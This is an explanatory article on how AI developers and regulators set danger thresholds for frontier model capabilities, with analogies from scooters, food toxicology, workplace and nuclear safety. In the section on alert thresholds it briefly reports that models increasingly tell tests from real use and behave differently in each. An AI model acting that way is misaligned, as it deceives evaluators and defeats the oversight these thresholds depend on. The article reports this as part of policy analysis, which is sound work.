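# Setting danger thresholds for AI capabilities where no agreed quantitative limit exists

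## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold describes an ability that leads an AI developer to treat a model as dangerous unless safeguards are in place. The ability might be guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon, or breaking into a company's network without human help. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, publish these thresholds in policies called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. At least twelve companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, part of a series of expert reviews that governments started.

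Most of these thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. In its framework, a developer may commit to extra safeguards once a model can "meaningfully" assist a novice in building a weapon, without stating how much assistance or added danger counts as meaningful. Most dangerous capabilities have no agreed numerical limit, but developers still have to decide whether to release their models.

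### Hazard, harm, risk, capability and threat model

Suppose a town lets a firm rent out electric scooters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, such as a scooter moving among pedestrians. The harm is the damage itself, such as a pedestrian's broken hip. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a likely graze and a very unlikely death can both deserve the town's attention. A capability is something the scooter can do, such as reach 40 kilometres an hour, even if no one ever rides it that fast.

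A threat model describes how a capability could lead to a specific harm, including who acts and what they need. In the town, for example, a fifteen-year-old might borrow a parent's rental account, ride along the pavement at full speed on market day, and be unable to stop when somebody steps out of a shop. If the account were harder to borrow or the pavement were empty, the same top speed would do far less damage.

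For AI, the path from capability to harm is longer and has mostly never happened, so analysts have to construct it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two ways to start. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen, and ask where a model would have helped, or begin with what a model can do and project how someone might misuse it. Good threat modelling combines both and produces a scenario that specifies the tasks, the attacker's skill and the other tools the attacker would need.

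Separating capability from harm matters more for AI than for scooters, because the most worrying capabilities are often also useful. The Forum gives the example of biological research, where skills that speed up drug discovery could also make it easier to produce a weapon. Detecting such a skill in a test therefore does not by itself establish harm.

Risk also has to be measured against a baseline. If a shop next door already rents mopeds to teenagers, the scooters add less danger than they would in a town without any. A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what already exists, including the danger from other available models. A developer can use a baseline that moves as other models are released or one fixed at a point in time, and the Forum sees a drawback in each. A fixed baseline may hold back a careful company while its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline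 allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little danger but the total keeps rising.

### From tolerated harm to safeguards

The town council decides to tolerate one serious scooter injury a year. With 100,000 rides a year, that is a 1 in 100,000 chance per ride. This is a risk threshold, a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. According to accident records, scooters with a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour stay within that limit, so the council makes 20 the capability threshold. An inspector tests each model on a rolling bench and, because the bench is slightly inaccurate, more closely inspects any model with a reading of 18 or more. Scooters found to be faster than 20 may be used only by licensed riders, and only on roads.

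A complete limit for an AI capability would need the same five links.

| Link | Scooter town | Frontier AI, as of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that society tolerates | One serious injury a year | Mostly words such as "severe"; some texts give a figure for deaths or economic damage |
| Risk threshold | 1 in 100,000 per ride | Usually no number |
| Capability threshold | Top speed of 20 km/h | Usually words describing an ability |
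| Test score that indicates it | Bench reading of 18 km/h | Often a number |
| Safeguards it triggers | Licence check, roads only | Words listing measures, seldom with a required strength |

The evidence for the first row is fairly strong. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, and many thresholds rested on terms like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young field will naturally do badly against the habits of industries with decades of practice. They also scored written commitments, the only evidence available to outsiders, so a company may be more exact in private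 than on paper.

On the second link, Bengio and colleagues find that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power. The scooter example is most misleading about the next step, getting from a risk threshold to a capability threshold. The town had accident records connecting speed to injuries, but no comparable record connects what a model can do to how many people it would hurt. Experts at a 2025 meeting, summarised in OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, named translating between risk and capability as a separate difficulty.

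The fourth link involves numbers because tests produce scores, and a few companies set their thresholds there. According to the overview by Bengio and colleagues, xAI bases its thresholds on scores from public benchmarks (standardised sets of test questions or tasks), and the coding company Magic uses quantitative thresholds on capability benchmarks. Anyone can then check whether a model has crossed the threshold. But what a score means depends on the links above it. If a framework sets the danger threshold at 60% on a virology exam, someone still has to show what a person could do with a model that scores 60% but not with one that scores 50%.

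The last step, linking thresholds to safeguards, is also mostly described in words rather than numbers. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds set in pairs, so that a model that reaches a given level on a risk indicator must have safeguards that reach a given level on a control indicator. They more often found promises to develop safeguards later, or wording such as "may consider" attached to serious steps like a pause in development.

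A company that never states a risk threshold still has an implicit one, because its decisions to restrict access, add monitoring or delay a release imply that it found some level of risk acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* observes that risk thresholds are often implicit in this way. Stelling and colleagues point out that an unstated tolerance is hard for outsiders to scrutinise, and that nobody can easily see when a company has loosened it.

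### Four kinds of threshold

In AI policy, "threshold" can mean several different things. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford, uses the word for any predefined point above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary. Its table of terms separates thresholds by what they measure. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) divides them in much the same way and weighs the merits of each kind.

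**Training-compute thresholds** are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. They are the easiest of the four kinds to apply, since a developer can measure compute directly and an outsider can verify it. Compute is an indicator of danger only because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. That link is loose, and it weakens whenever better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss a small but dangerous model while overloading evaluators with large harmless ones. The Forum concludes that compute works at best as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also discusses this use.

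**Risk thresholds** are the only kind that directly limits what people care about, the likelihood of a given amount of harm. They can work in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. That figure is backed by a good understanding of how aircraft fail and a great deal of data on how often they do. Frontier AI has little of either, and the harm also depends on what people do with the model. A company or a society can therefore use a risk threshold to state how much risk it is prepared to accept, but at present nobody can reliably tell whether a particular model exceeds it. Choosing the figure is also a value judgement, which the precision of a probability can hide.

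**Capability thresholds** are the most commonly used type of threshold in frontier safety frameworks, according to the Forum's brief. They are a compromise, because a model's abilities are more directly related to danger than its compute is, and testing for an ability is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster. However, they don't account for context. The same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a few vetted laboratories can use, and a test of the ability alone will not show this difference.

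Documents define "capability threshold" differently. Schuett and colleagues define it by a model's capabilities together with the mitigations adequate to them, but note that others mean the capability alone and treat mitigations as a response to crossing the threshold. The definition at the head of this section follows the second, simpler usage. The Frontier Model Forum's longer report uses two thresholds. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without additional safeguards. A second threshold determines whether the model, with its safeguards added, is acceptable to deploy or train further. The survey uses "red line" for a stricter limit than either, which rules out a capability regardless of safeguards.

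**An alert threshold** is a test result, set below a capability threshold, that triggers closer assessment. The bench reading of 18 kilometres an hour was one, and the gap between 18 and 20 was its safety buffer. Google DeepMind's framework uses the term "alert thresholds" for its early-warning tests. Reaching an alert threshold does not by itself show that a model is dangerous, and a result below it is weaker reassurance than it seems. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. A model may also fail a task only because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. A low score means little without elicitation, which is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do.

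In 2025, several developers announced either that a new model had triggered an early warning or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a capability threshold. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, before they knew whether the model had crossed it.

### How thresholds entered AI policy

The first frontier safety frameworks, all voluntary, appeared in late 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a primer on such frameworks. At their core was the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take a stated protective step if a model reaches a stated capability. This approach was attractive partly because a company could make such a promise about a danger that did not yet exist.

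Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text archived by AGORA, commits each company to set out thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Each company must explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models come to the thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

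The Seoul commitments allow a company to base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, deployment context or other factors. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the threshold does not have to be a number. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field nine months after the Seoul summit and found no common definition or scale for deciding which risks are intolerable.

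At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate mitigations, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate and how they should be set. Meanwhile, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear.

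### Acting without the number

Frameworks take roughly three approaches when there is no agreed quantitative limit. Flagging means naming a capability as hazardous and studying it without setting a level that triggers safeguards. Bounding means setting one level below which a developer clears a model and a higher level above which the model is unacceptable, without specifying the exact limit between them. Provisional setting means setting a threshold that its authors expect to revise as evidence comes in.

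These names group existing practices and are not an official classification. One framework can also use more than one approach. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy tied safeguards to defined safety levels but also listed cyber operations as a risk still "under assessment".

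## Deriving a limit from tolerable harm, and why the result is not agreed

The scooter council worked backwards from a tolerated number of injuries to a top speed, with accident records as its guide. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that AI developers attempt something similar without the records. (The OECD's meeting summary has the same title but is a separate document.)

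"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then make its decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. A risk threshold might state, for example, that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The company would use that figure mainly to decide which abilities should count as dangerous, and would rarely consult it when deciding whether to release a particular model.

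### From a risk to an ability

Analysts need a threat model, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk model, to derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. For their example, an AI's ability to give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, analysts would estimate how the risk of deaths, economic damage and social disruption grows as the instructions improve. They would set the capability threshold at the point where that risk would pass the limit unless the company added safeguards.

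Ideally the risk model would include every path to harm, but nobody can build such a model for a technology with so many uses, so the proposal is to begin with a few key scenarios. Harm from any omitted path is then missing from the total, which makes the resulting capability threshold too lenient.

The company also has to decide what its risk threshold covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about as strict as the old limits added together. For AI, a threshold covering 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would miss a weapon that takes several years to develop. The threshold also has to specify which consequences count. If it covered only direct effects, it would include an attack carried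 out with the model's help but exclude harm to workers whose jobs the model replaced.

### Arguments for and against each kind of threshold

Risk thresholds let a company compare dangers in different fields using a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could make this comparison just by estimating its risks, but a limit fixed in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome estimate, which a company has strong reasons to do once it has trained an expensive model. A risk limit also leaves the company free to look for better safeguards, whereas a detailed rule might lock in the ones available today.

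The main argument against risk thresholds is the lack of reliable estimates. There have been few incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

A fixed limit may also tempt a company to understate the risk in its estimate, since it cannot move the limit, and the uncertainty makes this hard to detect. One remedy would be to have separate assessors estimate how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack: conceiving the weapon, acquiring the materials, increasing their quantity, formulating the agent and releasing it. Regulators could check the results, although they might have to make their own estimates to do so.

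Another objection is that AI is a general technology like electricity, and its maker cannot be held responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but think it only shows the need to define which harms are in scope. They think the case for holding the developer to a limit is strongest when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user.

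Capability thresholds are easier to apply, but companies have tended to set them by asking whether an ability could lead to a disaster, without considering how likely the disaster is. Such a threshold can be too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model cannot access it or if society has improved its defences.

For these reasons, risk thresholds are only advisory in the proposal. If the estimated risk under a capability threshold is too high, the company may still keep the threshold because the ability is very beneficial or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given the state of the evidence, but it loses some of the discipline that fixing a limit in advance was meant to provide. Crossing a risk threshold could still have consequences short of a ban, such as notifying the board or the regulator, or bringing in outside testers.

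### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a government will tolerate a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, or about one extra attack in a thousand years. The yearly risk is roughly the number of serious attempts in a year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. (Strictly, this gives the expected number of successful attacks, which is almost the same as the chance of at least one when both are small.) If the model does not change how many people try, then:

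permitted rise in success per attempt = tolerated rise in yearly risk ÷ attempts per year

| Serious attempts per year | Permitted rise in success per attempt | People needed in each group of a trial to detect that rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one a decade) | 1 percentage point | About 2,300 |
| 1 | 0.1 percentage points | About 160,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 percentage points | About 16 million |

The government has chosen one level of acceptable harm, but the resulting limit on the model varies a hundredfold depending on how many attackers there are. No test of the model can determine that number.

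The last column uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions. It assumes that 1% of attempts succeed without the model and that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even in the most lenient row, the trial would need about 4,600 people, and participants could not be allowed to build a weapon. Developers therefore have to use substitutes, such as exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and then argue about how to interpret the scores.

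The example also leaves out the possibility that the model could encourage more people to try, which would raise the risk even if no single attempt became more likely to succeed. With one attempt a year and a 1% chance of success, doubling the number of attempts would add a percentage point to the yearly risk, ten times the tolerated increase.

### Figures for the harm without a probability

Some organisations put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A cyberattack that cost $60 billion would therefore count as catastrophic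 in the UK register but fall short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. OpenAI says it set that threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The Forum found no standard figure across AI developers, and gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale damage.

These figures define how large a harm must be to matter, but a risk threshold also needs a limit on how likely that harm may be. Suppose two companies adopt OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and both consider an event that would kill 5,000 people. One accepts a 1 in 100 chance of the event each year, and the other accepts a 1 in a million chance. The first is accepting 50 expected deaths a year and the second one expected death every 200 years, even though their published definitions are identical.

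OpenAI describes the tolerable level of risk in words. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that has reached its "High" capability level. Its capability thresholds are also descriptions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached "Critical", the higher of its two levels, in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. The finding is serious, but the threshold attaches no probability to an attack. The wording may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

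Borrowing a probability from another industry would not produce an agreed limit either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million (a British limit for transporting dangerous substances) to one in 100 billion (a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels). The difference in activities may explain some of the gap, but an AI regulator looking for a precedent could still choose from figures that differ by a factor of 100,000. In the worked example, any change in the tolerated risk changes the permitted rise in success by the same factor.

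### What the experts agreed on

The survey by Schuett and colleagues gives some idea of how far specialists are from agreeing on a limit. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants were spread fairly evenly across universities, government, business and civil society, and nearly a third lived in the United States. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). All the questions were optional, and only 116 people reached the end. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants before closing on 1 October.

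Agreement was strongest on how thresholds should work. Respondents wanted outsiders to be able to verify them (an average of 1.56) and worried that conflicts of interest could influence how they are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). They also agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91).

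Support weakened as the statements came closer to setting an actual number. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as numerical ranges, averaged only 0.62, and 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it, the largest neutral share for any statement. Responses averaged exactly zero on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release. Respondents agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13), so even an agreed threshold would not settle what should happen when a model crosses it.

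Respondents gave mild support overall (0.54) to basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, the central step in the proposal by Koessler and colleagues. Those outside the private sector tended to agree (0.70), while those in it were close to neutral (−0.08). About a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the comparison rests on a few dozen people at most, but it suggests that the companies that would have to derive the thresholds are less supportive of this step than everyone else. Private-sector respondents were also less inclined to agree that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (0.67, compared with 1.46 for other respondents).

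The survey never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have made thresholds seem desirable. Some participants questioned in their free-text answers whether thresholds suit AI at all.

### Unreliable estimates

Part of the disagreement is about facts, and better evidence could reduce it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and lists what remains unresolved. It includes building complete risk models for frontier AI among the problems on which scientists have not reached a consensus. Analysts also have little guidance on how to feed test results into a risk model, and few assessments involve a representative number of human participants. A test may therefore measure an AI model's ability quite well and still leave analysts guessing how much that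 ability would help a real attacker.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Murray and colleagues in 2025, for turning benchmark scores into estimates of risk. Analysts choose a few representative scenarios and break each into a sequence of events. In one scenario, for example, a criminal group might use AI to collect the email addresses of small firms, write malicious software and compose convincing messages to trick the staff. The analysts first estimate how often the group would attack if it had no AI, how likely each step would be to succeed and how much damage would result. They then look for benchmarks that indicate how far an AI model would change each of these figures, and combine the new estimates statistically into an overall risk. Researchers have applied the method to nine models of cybersecurity risk.

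With this method, a critic can object to one step and see how much the total changes. But someone still has to judge how a higher score affects a criminal's chances. Where there are no data, analysts usually turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. Ziosi and colleagues think too little work has been done on how to use this technique properly for frontier AI and what its limits are.

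Small disagreements can also grow when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the most worried expert gives each step twice the probability that the least worried expert does. The most worried expert's estimate of the overall risk is then 32 times as high. An averaged estimate would hide this spread, which is one reason Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision.

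Companies may also express their estimates in forms that are hard to compare. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a single word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a probability distribution. A regulator could therefore be unable to tell which of two companies is running the greater risk, even if both follow the code.

### Different baselines

Two analysts who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a model exceeds the limit if they measure the increase from different starting points. In the invented example, the row with one attempt a year permits an increase of 0.1 percentage points. An attacker might succeed 1% of the time with the tools of 2021, 3% with the AI models already on the market, and 3.05% with a new model. The new model's increase is 2.05 points when measured against 2021, about twenty times the limit, but only 0.05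 points when measured against what attackers can already use, which is within the limit.

Developers compare their models against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice weapon-builder with the help available from 2021 tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model enabled anything that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, did not. Ziosi and colleagues found other baselines, such as human performance or the company's own previous model. Capability thresholds with nearly identical wording can therefore permit very different levels of danger.

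Both baselines are useful, because the older one shows how much danger AI has added in total and the newer one shows what difference withholding this particular model would make. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include the systems they expect rivals to release in the newer baseline, each could justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless too. They also recommend stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

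More research would not show which baseline is correct. Companies and regulators could agree to use one of them, or to report the risk against several, but so far they have done neither.

### Different values

Even with reliable estimates and a shared baseline, somebody would have to decide how much risk is worth taking. People who use a model to develop drugs or write software receive many of its benefits, and its developer earns the revenue. The victims of an attack might never have used the model and could live in a country that had no part in the decision, because companies offer their models worldwide.

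Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries have set acceptable levels of risk mainly by looking at the risks people already take in everyday activities such as driving, copying limits from other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey were neutral about using everyday behaviour (−0.02) and mildly supported using limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). None of the three stood out as a method experts would accept as authoritative.

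Cost-benefit analysis at least makes the trade between risk and benefit explicit. Maritime regulators decided how much benefit should justify the risk of one death by taking the ratio from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Applied to AI, this method would miss the value of a scientific discovery that helps millions of people but earns its developer little. It would also add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, and people exposed to the risk might object to that. Some existing rules do consider who bears the risk. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the risk falls on people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

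How cautious to be is also a value judgment. A stricter limit is less likely to let a dangerous model through but more likely to block a harmless and useful one, and technical analysis cannot settle how many mistakes of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other. Combining risks requires value judgments too. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, or how to add economic damage to lost lives and violated rights.

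The Frontier Model Forum represents the developers, but it accepts that the final decision on these trade-offs needs public debate and appropriate governance. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. They also think that because the choice is difficult, work on it should start early to leave enough time for careful debate.

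## How other safety fields act before a limit is agreed

Regulators of food, chemicals and factories often have to decide how much exposure to allow while scientists still disagree about how much is harmful. Most of their methods produce a number, but it is usually a working convention based on incomplete evidence.

### Dividing a harmless dose by 100

Toxicologists seldom know the dose at which a chemical starts to harm people, because it would be unethical to test for it on them. They give the chemical to animals at several doses and record the highest dose with no observed adverse effect. They then divide that dose by an uncertainty factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. *Margin of Exposure*, a guide from the European Food Safety Authority, gives the combined factor of 100 as the minimum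 for substances that neither damage genes nor cause cancer.

For example, rats given one food flavouring for 28 days showed no adverse effect at 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 would give a limit of 0.6 milligrams per kilogram, or 36 milligrams a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms. *Safety evaluation of certain food additives and contaminants* (2011), by a joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, estimated that a daily consumer takes in only 0.6 milligrams a day. The committee compared this intake, per kilogram of body weight, directly with the rat dose, without calculating the 36-milligram limit. It found a gap of at least 6,000-fold and had no safety concern.

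The factors of 10 are conventions, and regulators adjust them. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), chooses safety factors according to the quality of the data, the severity of the effect and whether the evidence comes from animals (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, 2001). The resulting limit still depends on the original experiment. A study with few animals can miss a rare harm and make a dose look safer than it is.

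### The provisional value for lead

The WHO committee also sets tolerable intakes for contaminants, some of which it labels provisional. According to INCHEM, an online library of chemical safety reports, the committee first set a provisional tolerable weekly intake for lead of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. It later halved the value to 25. INCHEM's *Lead* records that the committee kept this limit in 1999 and concluded that the lead then found in food would have negligible effects on the development of infants and children.

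In June 2010 the committee withdrew the value. Its main evidence was a pooled analysis of 1,333 children in the United States, Mexico, Kosovo and Australia, followed from birth or early infancy. Children with more lead in their blood had lower IQ scores, and the decline was steepest at low concentrations. One of the six curves the committee tried allowed for a harmless level of lead, but it fitted the data no better than a straight line without one.

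A 20-kilogram child consuming the full weekly allowance would take in about 71 micrograms a day (25 micrograms per kilogram × 20 kilograms ÷ 7 days). The committee estimated that a child would lose 3 IQ points at 63 micrograms a day, or at 38 using a more cautious model. The intake classed as tolerable would therefore lower the child's IQ by at least 3 points. These estimates are very uncertain (the range for the first is 11 to 296 micrograms). A loss of 3 points would be hard to notice in one child, but if a whole population's average fell by that much, 57% more people would score below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability.

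Because the committee found no sign of a harmless dose, it did not replace the limit of 25 with a lower one. Its estimates can still show where the problem is worst. Under the cautious model, each 0.6 micrograms per kilogram a day lowers a 20-kilogram child's IQ by about one point. The average American six-year-old took in 0.06 micrograms per kilogram a day, which corresponds to a loss of a tenth of a point. In Europe, estimates of average intake for children aged four to seven ranged from 0.8 to 2.6 micrograms, which corresponds to a loss of between just over one point and more than three.

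Countries were reducing lead exposure during the eleven years between the decision to keep the official value and the decision to withdraw it, and this protected children even while the value was too high. WHO reports that average blood lead levels fell by 39% in the five years after programmes such as the removal of lead from petrol.

### When no dose is known to be safe

Toxicologists have the same difficulty with chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, since even a small dose may add some risk. For these chemicals, EFSA calculates a margin of exposure by dividing a dose that causes a small, measurable effect in animals by the dose that people receive. To be cautious, assessors use the lower end of the statistical estimate for the animal dose. EFSA's *Assessing the safety of genotoxic and carcinogenic impurities* treats a margin of 10,000 or more as generally of low concern.

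Suppose the animal dose for a contaminant is 1 milligram per kilogram a day and most people take in 0.00005 milligrams. The margin is 20,000, so the concern is low. If people who eat a lot of one food take in 0.001 milligrams, their margin is only 1,000, and officials have a reason to look at that food first. (These figures are invented.)

EFSA says explicitly that the margin of exposure method indicates a level of concern without quantifying the risk, so a margin of 1,000 does not mean that one person in 1,000 will get cancer. The method remains in use, and Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025) published guidance on it for EFSA in *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach*.

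A large margin does not remove the duty to reduce exposure. In *Risk characterisation methods*, a British advisory committee on cancer risk recommends using the margin to set priorities and communicate risks. It also says that exposure to any chemical without an identifiable threshold should be as low as reasonably practicable, which some industries call "as low as reasonably achievable".

British workplace rules in 2001 combined this principle with a numerical limit. For substances that caused cancer or asthma and had no identifiable safe level, regulators set a maximum exposure limit at the level that ventilation and good working practice could reasonably achieve in the job where exposure was hardest to control. Employers were not allowed to exceed the limit and had to reduce exposure further wherever reasonably practicable. HSE did not present the limit as a safe level.

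### Precautions without an exposure limit

Many workplace materials have no exposure limit, often because nobody has studied them enough. Control banding lets employers choose precautions anyway. Employers sort materials by how hazardous they appear, how much is used and how easily they get into the air, and each combination has a standard set of precautions. A few grams of a mildly irritating powder might need only good ventilation, while sacks of a dusty powder suspected of causing cancer would need sealed equipment or specialist advice. Because the bands are coarse, some employers will pay for more protection than they need. A material whose hazard nobody suspects may also end up in too low a band.

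The WHO committee does something similar with flavourings, which it sorts into three classes by chemical structure, each with its own intake threshold. It cleared one flavouring in the middle class without requiring more toxicity data because it expected the body to break the flavouring down into harmless products, and because the estimated intake, 0.45 milligrams a day, was below the class threshold. The flavouring in the rat study belonged to the most suspect class, and its intake of 0.6 milligrams was above the threshold, so the committee needed the rat study to clear it.

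### Between unacceptable and broadly acceptable

HSE uses two risk limits with a wide region between them. This scheme develops ideas from an earlier HSE document on nuclear power stations, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which was written for sites with major accident hazards. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) The figures below are guidelines for one person's risk of death.

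| Yearly risk of death | Region | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, except in exceptional cases |
| Between the two limits | Tolerable | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable and review it periodically |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Usually no further action |

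Suppose a factory's 500 workers each face a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of being killed at work, and new machine guards would halve it to 1 in 10,000. The guards would prevent an average of 500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05 deaths a year. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth about £50,000 a year. The factory should buy the guards if they cost £30,000 a year. An employer can normally refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the factory may also have to buy them at £60,000 a year but could refuse at £5 million.

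Most regulation deals with risks that fall between the limits. HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because even dangerous industries keep risks well below them. In construction, for example, the yearly risk of death in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. Employers usually start from established good practice rather than calculating the risk for every hazard.

A single accident could kill many people even where the risk to each individual is low. HSE therefore proposed a separate limit for major industrial sites, under which an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the estimated risk there, and ministers, rather than regulators, judged it just tolerable after improvements.

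When a hazard is too uncertain to estimate but there is good reason to believe it might cause serious harm, HSE constructs credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely worst case to the worst possible one, and chooses controls on the assumption that the harm is real. For example, it may treat a suspected carcinogen as if it does cause cancer. HSE also warns against "paralysis by analysis", which means using the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision.

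### Nuclear safety goals

Nuclear regulators have better evidence behind their numbers. In the UK, according to Koessler and colleagues, a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. US regulators use numerical safety goals when they consider new general requirements for plants. One goal covers the risk to individuals within a mile of a plant, and another covers the risk to the population within 50 miles.

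Serious reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their probability by counting them, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which operators have recorded over many years. If a cooling pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, two independent pumps would both fail once in a million attempts. But if the two share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of losing both is about 100 times higher.

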